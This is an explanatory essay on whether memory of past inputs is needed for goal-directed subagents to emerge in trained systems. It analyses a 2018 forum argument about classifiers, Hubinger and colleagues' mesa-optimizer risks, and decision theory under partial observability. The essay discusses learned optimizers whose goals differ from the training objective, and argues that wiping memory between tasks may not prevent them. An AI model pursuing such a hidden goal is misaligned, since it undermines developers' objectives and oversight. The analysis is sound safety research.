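# Whether Memory of Past Inputs Is Needed for Goal-Directed Subagents to Emerge

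## The question and the kinds of memory it involves

A goal-directed subagent is a part of a larger system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. AI safety researchers are interested in these subagents because training a neural network might produce one without anyone designing it or choosing its goal. People disagree about whether this can happen in a system that retains nothing of its past inputs. One argument from 2018 is that it is very unlikely in most classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

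An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat" or "dog". Many classifiers are feedforward networks. IEEE's *Feedforward neural networks* explains that signals in these networks travel in one direction only, from the input layer to the output, without cycles. The network retains nothing from one photograph when it processes the next, so it gives a photograph of a dog the same label whether it sees that photograph alone or after ten thousand photographs of cats.

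The other system, presented in *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), is a controller for robot arms that handle objects, and it carries information from one step to the next. At each step the controller reads a set of stored tables of numbers, one 128-by-128 table for each layer of the network that produces the movements. It then issues a short run of movements, and once the camera has recorded the result, it writes a trace of both the movements and the result into the tables. It also keeps a compressed copy of the first camera image. When a new task begins, the tables return to their starting values and a new first image replaces the old one. This memory is meant for tasks like one in which the robot moves a block and must later return it to its original position, which the camera no longer shows.

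A robot can work without memory of past inputs, just as the classifier does. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) surveyed controllers that turn images and instructions into robot movements and found that most act on the current time step alone. Processing long histories takes a lot of computation, and a controller trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

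Could only the controller with stored tables come to contain a part with its own goal? If so, developers would have an easy safeguard. They could build systems without memory, or wipe the memory often, and inspect only systems that retain it. If not, a classifier without memory might need inspecting too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A trained network might search powerfully for ways to reach some objective even though its programmers never intended any such search, and that objective might differ from the one they trained it on.

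Developers already rely on forgetting to some extent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually build language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and uses software tools) to reset after each task. Most safety reasoning therefore covers a single task and assumes that the agent will behave well if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorized. That reasoning fails once stored information from one task can shape or authorize actions in another. Ding and colleagues are concerned with poisoned notes and outdated permissions rather than subagents, but anyone hoping to prevent subagents by resetting the system would be relying on the same boundary between tasks.

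### The basic terms

Training automatically adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that the outputs score better, much as a cook adjusts the salt in a recipe after each tasting. The training objective is the measure used to score the outputs. For an image classifier, it is some measure of error on labelled pictures. For a system that acts over many steps, it is usually the expected sum of rewards, the formula Murphy (2024) gives at the start of *Reinforcement Learning*.

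A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, based on the inputs the system has received. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, after which the situation resets, as when card players shuffle the deck after a hand. The players still remember the last hand, but an artificial agent typically does not remember its last episode because, as Murphy notes, it resets its internal state along with the task.

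A memoryless function is a system whose output depends only on the present input and its fixed parameters. A plain kitchen scale is one: it shows the weight of whatever lies on it, whatever lay there before. A scale with a tare button, which subtracts the weight of the bowl, has internal state, information that it carries from one step to the next and can change. In Murphy's notation, an agent at step t has an internal state zₜ, and its policy π selects an action from that state:

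aₜ = π(zₜ)

The environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and a state-update function SU computes the next state:

zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

A memoryless function is the special case in which the new state is the new observation, so the action depends on oₜ alone. Memory of past inputs is internal state, or a stored record, that depends on earlier inputs. A system can have internal state without this kind of memory. For example, a counter that goes up by one at every step carries state that no input affects.

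Whether such memory is useful depends on the task. In a partially observed task, the present input leaves out something that matters for choosing the best action. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each of which requires a different move.

A system is goal-directed if it chooses outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, and continues to do so when circumstances change. A commuter who takes the bus when the trains are cancelled is goal-directed, because they change their route to reach the same destination. A bottle cap is not goal-directed, although it reliably keeps water in. Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to distinguish what people optimized a thing for from what the thing itself optimizes for, and they group image classifiers in general with the bottle cap. Training reduces the classifiers' error, but they do not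 normally run a search of their own. A trained system that does search among options according to an objective is a learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

A subagent is a goal-directed part or process within a larger system, like the sales department of a firm. It is unaligned if its goal differs from the training objective, as when a firm's owners want profit but sales staff on commission sign up customers who will never pay. Hubinger and colleagues describe how such a mismatch could arise in a machine. Suppose training rewards a system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which goal the system had acquired. Their example concerns a whole network, and researchers disagree on when part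 of a network counts as a subagent. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean "subagent", while *Selection processes for subagents* looks for several agents that arise from training within one network.

### Five places where information can sit

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in language models and agents, reports that memory is usually divided into the model's parameters, the text it is currently working on, and outside storage. The question about subagents needs a finer division, because parameters that stay fixed during use behave quite differently from parameters that keep changing, and because a network also holds information briefly while it computes.

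| Place | Does it depend on past inputs? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | On training data only, not on inputs received in use | Until someone retrains the system |
| Intermediate results within a single pass | No, only on the present input | Until the network gives its output |
| Recurrent state or context window | Yes | Usually one episode or session |
| Records outside the network | Yes, if the system or its software writes them from inputs | Until someone deletes or overwrites them |
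| Changes made to parameters between episodes | Yes, on inputs from earlier episodes | Until later changes overwrite them |

Fixed parameters can hold a great deal of information about the world, all of it from training. Even the image classifier has this kind of memory. But its parameters don't change as it classifies photographs, so they hold no record of the ones it has already classified.

A single pass is one run of a network from input to output, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes such a network as nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each function is a layer and each layer after the first works on the previous layer's output. The classifier therefore holds information briefly during a pass, but none of it comes from an earlier photograph.

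The robot controller keeps recurrent state in its tables. A language model's context window, the text it can take in at once, does a similar job by different means. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, explains that the software around the model stores the conversation so far and, with every call, sends it to the model along with the user's new message. Waites puts the limit at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for current models and perhaps a million for the largest. When the window fills up, the software cuts the history short or has a language model summarize it, which loses details.

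Under this arrangement, whether a chatbot has memory depends on what the system includes. If the whole window counts as present input, the network alone computes a memoryless function on each pass. The network together with the software that stores the conversation does have memory of past inputs. Anyone claiming that memory is or is not necessary therefore has to specify which system they mean.

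Records outside the network include files, databases and an agent's notes to itself, but not all of them are memory of past inputs. A reference library that stays the same is more like a set of fixed parameters. Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction when they point out that retrieval tests mostly use a static collection of documents, whereas an agent that runs for months writes to its store from its own experience.

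Parameters change between episodes when developers, or the system's own software, continue training the system after it has entered use. In Murphy's scheme, a learning algorithm updates the parameters on a slower time scale than the internal state. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes a model's stored activations as session memory, while edits to its weights (the bulk of its parameters) can last from session to session. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Ding and colleagues describe a system called TMEM that writes to a small set of fast-changing weights within an episode, which makes those weights work much like recurrent state.

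In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores state across episodes "currently completely hypothetical". Seven years later, Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works for their survey of persistent state. Much of that material concerns stores outside the network, so not all of it fits the 2019 description, but systems that carry information across episodes now exist.

Where information is stored also affects how easily it can be checked. According to *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in agents that handle images as well as text, information held in a network's internal states or weights is generally harder to inspect, edit or trace to a particular observation than an external record. An auditor can look for a plan more easily in a file of notes than in tables of numbers like the robot controller's.

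### Four questions, and what "needed" means

Memory can do several different jobs, and the main question divides accordingly.

- **Is memory needed to act well?** The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* gives a shopper's rule: buy four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Today's price tag does not show that average, so the shopper must have kept track of it.
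- **Is memory needed to compute a plan?** Comparing possible courses of action takes a number of steps, and a single pass has only so many layers. Stored intermediate results would let the calculation continue over several passes. Here memory supplies time to compute, and the earlier inputs may be of no interest at all.
- **Is memory needed to learn during use?** A gambler in front of two unfamiliar slot machines finds out which pays better by trying them, and each pull is worth something later only if its result leaves a trace.
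- **Is memory needed to keep a goal over time?** A project of many steps comes to nothing if the later steps serve a different goal from the earlier ones. The goal might have to sit in internal state, or it might sit in fixed parameters, which are the same at every step anyway.

The answers can differ. A newspaper chess puzzle shows the whole position, so remembering yesterday's puzzle doesn't help the solver choose a move, but finding the mate can still require a long calculation with many unfinished lines to keep track of.

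"Needed" is also ambiguous, as the shopper's rule shows. Following the rule exactly logically requires a record of past prices. In a town where the price of rolls never changes, a shopper without records would do just as well, so good performance there doesn't require one. In intermediate cases, a record might help without being required.

For subagents, these senses call for different evidence. If memory is logically required, no memoryless function can contain a goal-directed part, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim. If memory is required for good performance, memoryless systems with subagents can exist, but they score worse than other systems on the training objective, so training tends not to produce them. Testing this requires comparing how well the different systems do on a given task. The weakest claim, that memory makes subagents more likely to appear, is about how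 often training produces them. Hubinger and colleagues argue for something close to this, that the ability to save and recall information "could make it easier" for a trained system to carry out complex optimization. The 2018 argument about classifiers also concerns likelihood.

A developer who leaves memory out as a safeguard would like it to be logically necessary for goal-directed subagents to emerge. If memory only makes them more likely, leaving it out lowers the risk by an amount nobody has yet measured, and the developer still has to inspect the system's internals.

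## The argument that unrelated inputs leave no use for an agent

On 11 July 2018, the user anon1 published *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the post, anon1 argues that a classifier is very unlikely to develop a misaligned subagent unless it models fairly complex interactions through time, either directly or in some subtask. anon1's reasoning is that an agent has memory, and memory helps only when earlier inputs carry information about later ones. A program that sorts unrelated photographs gains nothing from memory, so agents should be rare among the programs that sort photographs well.

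The post is short and informal, and anon1 presents many of its steps as intuitions. In it, anon1 thanks Scott Garrabrant and Evan Hubinger for discussing the ideas. Eleven months later, Hubinger, Garrabrant and other colleagues published a paper on the closely related question of under what circumstances a trained model will itself be an optimizer.

### What the definitions settle in advance

An agent, as anon1 defines it, is a function that takes an input and an internal state and returns an output and a new internal state, which is essentially the arrangement in Murphy's notation. This is much broader than "goal-directed". It includes plants and bacteria, as anon1 points out. It also includes the kitchen scale with a tare button. An agent need not have consistent or even coherent goals. The definition is deliberately broad because anon1 wants it to cover basically everything that could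 be dangerous, and thinks that an AI system outside it is extremely likely to be safe.

The second definition is of an unaligned subagent. A function that an optimization procedure has selected contains one if it starts a subprocess that is an agent whose "goals" differ from the criteria of the optimization and might conflict with them. The quotation marks around "goals" are in the original. "Classifier" is also used loosely, since anon1 sometimes applies it to more general question-answering machines.

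The first definition can be read in two ways. On the loose reading, the internal state need not affect anything, so the plain kitchen scale and every other memoryless function are agents too. That can't be what anon1 means, because anon1 goes on to compare agents with memoryless functions. On the strict reading, the state must affect the output. Then no subagent can exist without internal state, but this is true only by anon1's definition of "agent", so it doesn't show what training can produce.

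The argument therefore depends heavily on the remark that systems outside the definition are extremely likely to be safe, for which anon1 gives no argument. In the maze example, every door in training was red. Suppose the trained network chooses each move from the current picture alone and always heads for the nearest red thing. It carries no state, so it isn't an agent in the strict sense, but in a maze with blue doors it would head for the wrong objects from any starting point. Whether this is safe depends on what the network is steering and how well it steers. It's debatable whether such a network has a goal, since it may be following a colour without any regard to outcomes, but falling outside the definition of an agent doesn't make it harmless.

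### The six claims

The argument has six numbered steps, and the post labels some of them as claims, some as intuitions and some as a mixture.

| Number | Label in the post | Content | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | On the same sequence of inputs, an agent does better than a memoryless function only if almost every input is highly correlated with the one before | None |
| 2 | Claim / assumption | A formula about what a powerful optimization process finds | A reasonable starting point, given present knowledge |
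| 3 | Claim | If most good classifiers for a task contain unaligned subagents, some important subtask involves highly correlated inputs | Claims 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Intuition | Such subtasks very likely involve modelling how things change or interact through time | Two examples: a video, a paragraph in a book |
| 5 | Intuition | For many interesting and difficult tasks, such modelling isn't key | None |
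| 6 | Claim / intuition | Optimization for those tasks is very unlikely to find a classifier with an unaligned subagent | Claims 2 and 3, Intuition 4 |

Photographs and video illustrate Claim 1. If a classifier is shown photographs in random order, the last photograph doesn't help predict the next one, so a record of it is useless. If the pictures are frames of a video, a record helps, because a dog that just went behind the sofa is probably still there. The post also gives a second wording, on which memory helps only if its contents are good evidence for what will happen next or what to do next. This wording is better because it covers cases such as a password heard once before an hour of noise, which is still useful afterward even though hardly any of the noise is related to it.

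The formula in Claim 2 is missing from stored copies of the post. What follows is therefore a reconstruction:

P(the process finds a classifier with an unaligned subagent) ≈ (good classifiers with unaligned subagents) / (all good classifiers)

In other words, the process is about as likely to end up at any one good classifier as at any other. The sentence after the formula suggests this reading, because anon1 admits there that certain optimization processes might favor or disfavor classifiers with unaligned subagents. That would be a natural caveat to a formula for a process that does neither. Claim 6 also needs a step of this kind to get from how common subagents are, which is the subject of Claim 3, to the probability of finding one. The reading fits Claim 3 less well, since that claim as worded is only about how common subagents are and would not need the formula, so the original may have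 differed somewhat.

Claim 3 includes subtasks because the parts of a classifier have their own inputs. Even if the photographs are unrelated, one part of the network may send another a series of closely related signals. The post then states the claim in reverse, saying that if a task has no important subtask of this kind, most good classifiers for it will not contain unaligned subagents.

Under Claim 1, an agent does no better than a memoryless function without correlated inputs, but it doesn't quite follow that agents are in the minority. Similarly, a spoiler doesn't help a family car in town traffic, but to conclude that most cars in town have no spoiler, we would also need to know what spoilers cost and how often manufacturers fit them anyway. The missing premise is that a useless agent makes a classifier harder to specify or harder to find, and anon1 supplies something like it only in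 the comments.

Intuition 4 has exceptions. One is a classifier that decides whether a partly filled sudoku grid has a solution. An obvious method is to try a digit and go back if it leads to a contradiction. Each trial grid is nearly the same as the previous one, and the method has to keep track of what it has already tried. The search is therefore an important subtask with highly correlated inputs, even though nothing in the puzzle changes through time. Counting the steps of the calculation as change through time would remove this exception, but Intuition 5 would then cover fewer tasks, because a difficult task often requires a long calculation.

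Claim 6 also has a problem because it uses Intuition 4 in reverse, inferring that a task without time modelling probably has no important subtasks with correlated inputs. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 50 have such subtasks, and 45 of these involve modelling time. Intuition 4 then holds, with five exceptions. If another 45 tasks have neither such subtasks nor time modelling, the exceptions are 5 of the 50 tasks without time modelling, or 10%, and the argument covers the rest. If only five tasks have neither, the exceptions are 5 of 10, or half. So Claim 6 also relies on Intuition 5, and on "a lot of" tasks there meaning a large share of them.

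Claim 6 is stronger than the steps before it. Most good classifiers for a task could be free of unaligned subagents even if 40% contained them. On the reconstructed formula, training would then find one of these classifiers with a probability of 40%, which is not very low.

### A person inside a single answer

The exception covers classifiers that model interactions through time indirectly, in a subtask. A subtask can begin and end while the classifier is working on one input, so the post does not claim that a classifier without memory is safe.

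The post's example is a process that selects functions for how accurately they predict human actions. anon1 supposes that the process finds a function that predicts by running extremely accurate simulations of humans. The simulated humans are agents, and they are very unlikely to want accurate predictions of human actions, so they are unaligned subagents.

A smaller case of the same kind is a classifier that receives one written question and chooses one of three labels. The question says that Nadia hung her car keys on a hook and went for a walk. Her brother then put the keys in his coat, went out and switched off his phone. Nadia comes home twenty minutes before her train leaves. The labels are that she drives to the station, takes a taxi or stays at home. Suppose the classifier finds the answer by simulating her.

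| Moment | What reaches the simulated Nadia | What she believes and wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clock | The keys are on the hook; she wants to catch the train | Goes to the hook |
| 2 | An empty hook | Her brother probably has the keys; she wants to catch the train | Phones him |
| 3 | No answer | She can't get the keys in time; she wants to catch the train | Calls a taxi |

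The classifier outputs "taxi". The simulated Nadia needed memory to reach that answer, because without a record of the empty hook she would have gone back to it after the failed phone call. Her inputs are also highly correlated, since each one results from what she did just before. She has an internal state and a goal. Her goal is to catch a train, while the training objective is to choose the label that matches what people actually do. By the post's definitions, she is an unaligned subagent.

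The classifier as a whole has received one question. When the next question arrives, about a dentist in Lisbon, nothing is left of Nadia, and the network starts again from the same fixed parameters. Her memories were intermediate results within a single pass and did not depend on any earlier question. The whole system is therefore a memoryless function that contains a part with memory. Wiping everything between questions does not prevent Nadia from existing, because she exists only while the network is answering a question.

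Nadia's question doesn't require a simulation. The rule "people who can't find their keys take a taxi" gives the right label, and a network could store many such rules. They probably stop working at some point if the predictions have to be very accurate, so the share of good classifiers that contain simulated people depends on how accurate a classifier must be to count as good. That share may rise from almost none at 70% accuracy to almost all at 99.9%. The post doesn't specify a threshold.

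A network can also represent what Nadia wants without containing anything that wants it, as a police file can record a burglar's motive. Unlike a file, the process in the table selects her actions based on their consequences, and it would select different ones if her brother answered the phone. But those actions take effect only inside a simulated house. For her goal to be dangerous to anyone outside, it would have to influence the label in a way that an accurate prediction would not. The example doesn't explain how this would happen, and the post claims only a potential conflict.

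The exception covers much of current AI. One of the two examples under Intuition 4 is understanding the meaning of a paragraph in a book, and language models train on enormous numbers of paragraphs, many of them about people who want things and act on what they remember. The post therefore offers some reassurance about a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, but almost none about a language model, even one that keeps no record of any conversation.

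### The exchange under the post

A commenter raised two objections, against Claims 1 and 3, and rejected Claim 6 because it depends on them.

The first objection is that training might produce an agent even where memory is no help, because the agent might be the simpler solution. The commenter's intuition is that it is often much easier to specify a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and a procedure for optimizing it than to specify every detail of the solution. In the case of the sudoku classifier, the rules of sudoku and an instruction to keep trying digits take up a few lines, while a list of every grid with its answer would be far too long to write down. The commenter concludes that any optimization process that searches through programs has a good chance of finding an agent, and counts gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as such a process.

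The commenter's objection doesn't refute Claim 1, its intended target, because Claim 1 is about which system performs better, and the commenter grants for the sake of argument that memory doesn't improve performance. The objection does weaken the inference from "no better" to "rare" and the assumption that training has no bias.

In reply, anon1 attributes the disagreement to different intuitions about how easy agents are to find, and says that a function that does A is generally easier to find than one that does both A and B. This is convincing when B is an extra, since a program that only labels photographs is easier to find than one that also plays the piano. It is much less convincing when B is how the program does A, which is the case the commenter describes. A sudoku solver searches in order to solve puzzles, so the searching is no reason to call it more complicated than a list of the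 answers.

But anon1's intuition becomes somewhat more plausible again if the subagent has to be unaligned. The commenter argues that agents are simple but doesn't explain why their goals would differ from the training objective. An agent that wants something else and still produces the right labels needs both a different goal and some reason to label correctly. That may well be an extra B. It may also add no complexity, as with the red doors, where the wrong goal was no more complicated than the right one. Neither comment addresses this question, although the core claim is about unaligned subagents, not agents in general.

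The second objection is that every task, including classification, has an agent-based solution. For example, a function could start up an agent, give it the classification task and output the agent's answer. The space of possible solutions always includes such a function unless the developers have deliberately excluded agents from it.

This time anon1 agrees that the search space will contain some agents, but replies that the claim was about probability. If Claims 1 and 2 are true, the process is very unlikely to find an agent for the tasks in question, though the chance isn't zero. This correctly answers the objection as it stands, because a solution can exist without the process ever finding it. The commenter's example also isn't an unaligned subagent, since an agent whose goal is to do the classification task has the same goal that the training objective rewards.

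The admission still means that anon1 does not think correlated inputs are logically necessary for a subagent, either in the classifier as a whole or in its subtasks. The remaining claim is about how often training produces a subagent.

### Whether "rare" implies "unlikely to be found"

With a small change, the commenter's construction is also an objection to the claim about frequency. Any good photograph classifier that contains no subagent can be put inside an agent that wants to be switched on again tomorrow. The agent expects accurate labels to bring this about, so it runs the classifier and passes on the label. The result is a second good classifier, which contains an unaligned subagent. The same construction works for every other classifier without a subagent, and with many different goals. If every program counts equally and program length is unlimited, good classifiers with unaligned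 subagents are at least as common as good classifiers without them. This holds for every task, including those for which Claim 3 implies that classifiers with unaligned subagents are a minority.

The natural fix is to give longer programs less weight, which penalizes a program that wraps an agent around the classifier. This is reasonable, and a real network has a limited number of parameters anyway. But the argument then depends on agents being complicated, and no longer on memory being useless when inputs are unrelated. The commenter and anon1 disagreed about whether agents are complicated in the first objection.

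It is also unclear what to count. The definition refers to a function that has a subagent, but in mathematics, two classifiers that give the same label to every possible photograph are the same function, even if one contains a simulated person and the other is a list. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, not on its input-output behaviour. We therefore have to count either programs or parameter settings. These can give very different shares, because a network usually has many parameter settings that compute the same function.

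Suppose that somebody settles all this and finds that classifiers with unaligned subagents really are rare. Training might still find them often. Let w(f) be the probability that training ends at a particular good classifier f. Then, given that it ends at a good classifier:

P(unaligned subagent) = (sum of w(f) over good classifiers with unaligned subagents) / (sum of w(f) over all good classifiers)

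If w(f) is the same for every f, this probability is their share of the good classifiers, as in the reconstructed Claim 2. With 10 such classifiers among 1,000 good ones, the probability is 1%. But if training is 100 times as likely to end at each of the 10 as at each of the others, the probability is 1,000/1,990, or about one half. If it is instead 100 times less likely to end at each of the 10, the probability is about 0.01%.

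*Selection processes for subagents* describes a process of this kind. Natural selection favoured genes that persist, and it produced organisms that pursue aims of their own. According to the paper, evolution is an imperfect local search, and humans seem far from the ideal blueprint for making genes persist. A local search changes what it already has in small steps, so its result depends on where it began and which changes helped along the way, and may have little to do with what proportion of good designs are of one type or another. The comparison doesn't refute Claim 6, however, because animals live among highly correlated inputs. A predator that was in the grass a second ago is probably still there, and anon1 would expect agents under those conditions.

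Gradient descent is also a local search, and it starts from more or less random parameters. Claim 6 therefore requires knowing, for each kind of task, whether this procedure is biased towards or against subagents, and by how much. anon1 offers only a base assumption about this, to use until somebody knows more.

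## When remembering past inputs improves action

According to Claim 1 of the 2018 post, the usefulness of memory depends on how strongly each input correlates with the one before it. The exact condition for memory to help is that past inputs carry information about the best action that the present input lacks.

Different histories, meaning sequences of past inputs and actions, can end in the same input o. Let Q(h, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and then plays as well as possible. If one action has the highest Q(h, a) after every history that ends in o, an agent that sees only o can take that action and lose no reward. If no single action is best after all of those histories, an agent without memory will sometimes choose badly. So memory improves performance exactly when the agent can't avoid such inputs without losing reward.

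Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove a closely related criterion. They compare an agent that sees only the history with one that also sees the hidden physical state. Not seeing the state costs nothing exactly when some action is best in all the states that fit the history. For a single decision, the same mathematics applies when one agent sees the present input and the other sees the whole history. With two possible actions, the expected loss from having less information is

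loss = ½ (E|δ| − |E[δ]|)

where δ is how much better the first action is than the second, given the extra information, and E is the average over what that information might turn out to be. If δ never changes sign, the two terms are equal and the loss is zero.

The loss from forgetting can also be small. Suppose a bridge is closed on 2% of days, and a courier who has forgotten the morning's road notice must choose between the bridge and a detour. Driving to the bridge when it is closed wastes 60 minutes, and taking the detour when the bridge is open wastes 10. The courier does best to always try the bridge, so remembering the notice would save only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes a day on average.

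### Tasks in which the present input is enough

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The process is fully observed if the agent sees the whole state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) cites a 1983 book by Ross for the result that fully observed Markov decision processes have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic.

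To see why, suppose a driver at a crossroads can see everything that matters for the rest of her trip, including the traffic, the fuel gauge and the clock. She turns left if she came from the north and right if she came from the south. But where she came from doesn't affect the rest of her trip, so each turn has the same prospects either way. One turn is at least as good as the other, and if she always takes it, she does at least as well as before. The same argument works at every crossroads, so she can drop the past from her rule.

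The state has to include the time. A football team losing by one goal should play differently after 85 minutes than after 10, even with every player in the same position. If the input leaves out the time, the agent has to keep track of it.

David Blackwell published an early result of this kind in 1964. According to the abstract on Celebratio Mathematica, he showed that if two variables come from a known distribution, there is no point in letting a choice depend on one of them, and he used this to obtain memoryless strategies for decisions made in stages. It matters that the distribution is known, because an agent that doesn't yet know how its task works may have to learn from past rewards.

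The unrelated photographs in the 2018 post also meet the condition, as long as the classifier's fixed parameters already reflect how common each label is. The best label for a given photograph then doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The driver's argument fails if she can't see everything that matters. *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory* (Ivanov, 2025) describes an agent that starts in one of two grey hallways, one ending in a red cell and the other in a blue cell. After walking to the end and back, the agent sees the same grey as before, but it has already seen the colour that identifies its hallway. If the two hallways call for different actions, the agent must remember that colour to know which action to take.

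Tasks like this are common. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan complained that all the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, covered only Markov decision processes, while in many real tasks the agent has incomplete knowledge of the state.

The standard way to deal with a hidden state is to keep a probability for each possibility. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defines this belief state as the probability of the hidden state given the history:

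bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts which state the action led to, and the factor before it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. In Ivanov's hallways, the belief is 50/50 until the agent reaches the end, when one hallway gets probability 1.

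As *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes, a policy for a partially observed task is also a policy for a second decision process, whose states are the agent's beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so the second process is fully observed and the driver's argument applies again. An agent that keeps its current belief can forget everything else, but it still has memory of past inputs because the belief depends on them.

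*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* concludes that memory is "a theoretical necessity, not merely an engineering convenience". This is too strong as a claim about every partially observed task, since not knowing the hidden state doesn't hurt performance if the same action is best in every state it could be. The classical results show that a belief about the hidden state is enough for optimal action, but as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, they don't show that an agent must have one.

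An agent can often manage with much less memory. Ivanov gives a task in which an agent receives five inputs, each 0 or 1, followed by a signal, and must then report whether there were at least three 1s. Four memory states are enough: no 1s so far, one, two, and three or more. A full belief would also track how many inputs have gone by, which the agent can ignore because the signal marks the end. Meng and colleagues consider a choice between two actions where the cost is the squared distance from a goal on a plane. They show that three numbers computed from the history are always enough to identify the better action, wherever the goal is, so the agent never has to reconstruct the hidden state.

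### Three small cases

A lamp shows red or green, and each second it keeps its colour with probability 0.9, so its colours in consecutive seconds have a correlation of 0.8. If the task is to name the present colour, memory doesn't help, because the agent only has to look. Memory doesn't help in predicting the next colour either, because guessing that the lamp will stay the same is right 90% of the time, and knowing earlier colours doesn't improve on that. Memory would help if the task were to name the colour shown a second ago, which an agent without memory gets right only 90% of the time.

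In the second case, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. A sensor reads it with 70% accuracy, and its errors are independent. An agent that gets three readings but retains only the last one is right 70% of the time. An agent that remembers all three can go with the majority, which is right if all three readings are correct or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

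The gain of 8.4 percentage points comes entirely from cases where both earlier readings disagree with the last one. This happens 21% of the time, and in those cases following the majority instead of the last reading raises the chance of being right from 30% to 70%.

With only two readings, remembering the first one doesn't make the agent's answers more accurate. If the two agree, the agent gives the same answer as it would without memory, and if they disagree, both answers are equally likely to be right. Remembering the first reading does let the agent be about 84% sure when the two agree, instead of 70%. This could become useful if the agent were also allowed to decline to answer when the readings conflict.

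In the third case, an agent sees an arrow that points left or right with equal probability. It then walks ten steps down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn the way the arrow pointed. Nothing in the corridor or at the junction depends on the arrow. An agent that can store one bit always turns correctly. Without memory, it turns correctly 50% of the time, assuming it can't record the direction in some other way, such as by walking along the left-hand wall when the arrow points left. In the formula, δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the loss is ½ (1 − 0) = ½.

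| Case | Correlation between inputs | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the lamp's present colour | 0.8 from one second to the next | 100% | 100% |
| Identifying the hidden bit from three readings | 0.16 between any two readings | 70% | 78.4% |
| Turning the way the arrow pointed | None between the arrow and later inputs | 50% | 100% |

Claim 1 requires almost every input to correlate highly with the one before, but memory helps most when the useful input correlates with nothing that follows it. anon1's second wording, about evidence for what to do next, is closer to the exact condition, but it omits that the present input may already provide the same evidence, as the lamp does.

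### Acting at random instead of remembering

An agent can sometimes make up for a lack of memory by acting at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a task with two places that look identical. To reach the goal, the agent must take one action at the first and a different action at the second. A memoryless policy never reaches the goal if it always responds to the same input with the same action, but it reaches the goal with probability 1 if it picks its actions at random. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, the random policy takes four steps on average, while an agent with memory needs two. Randomness doesn't help at the junction with the arrow, where the agent has only one try.

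*Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) reports that randomized memoryless policies can be arbitrarily better than deterministic ones, but that even the best of them can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Researchers disagree about how often randomness helps in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on whether it generally does, and suggests that the benefit depends largely on the structure of the agent's observations.

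Many partially observed tasks need little or no memory. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), some memoryless policy is optimal or nearly optimal in many real cases. It adds that developers may prefer memoryless policies even when they perform worse, because they are simpler to optimize and implement, and gives the example of a system that plays Atari games from the four most recent screen frames. This system does have a short memory, because three of the four frames are past inputs. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so a few earlier frames can supply most of the missing information.

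### What an agent must remember across hidden domains

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what any successful agent must store if its environment can vary without its being told. Each episode starts in one of several domains, which differ in what the agent's actions do. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, but is never told which domain it is in. It chooses its actions using only the goal and its memory, which is some function of its history.

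Their first theorem covers pairs of domains that share a bottleneck. For some goal, every sufficiently good policy must reach the same state s† at the same time t, with probability at least ρ, in both domains. No action that is good at s† in one domain can be good there in the other. In each domain, every good action must beat every action that isn't good by at least ε_gap in expected total reward.

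Suppose that, for every goal and in every domain, the agent's expected total reward is within ε_opt of the best possible. Rewards t steps away count for γᵗ of their value, where γ is a number below 1. Theorem 1 then gives a minimum difference between what the agent has in memory at s† in the first domain and in the second:

TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where ηᵢ = ε_opt / (ρ γ^tᵢ ε_gap)

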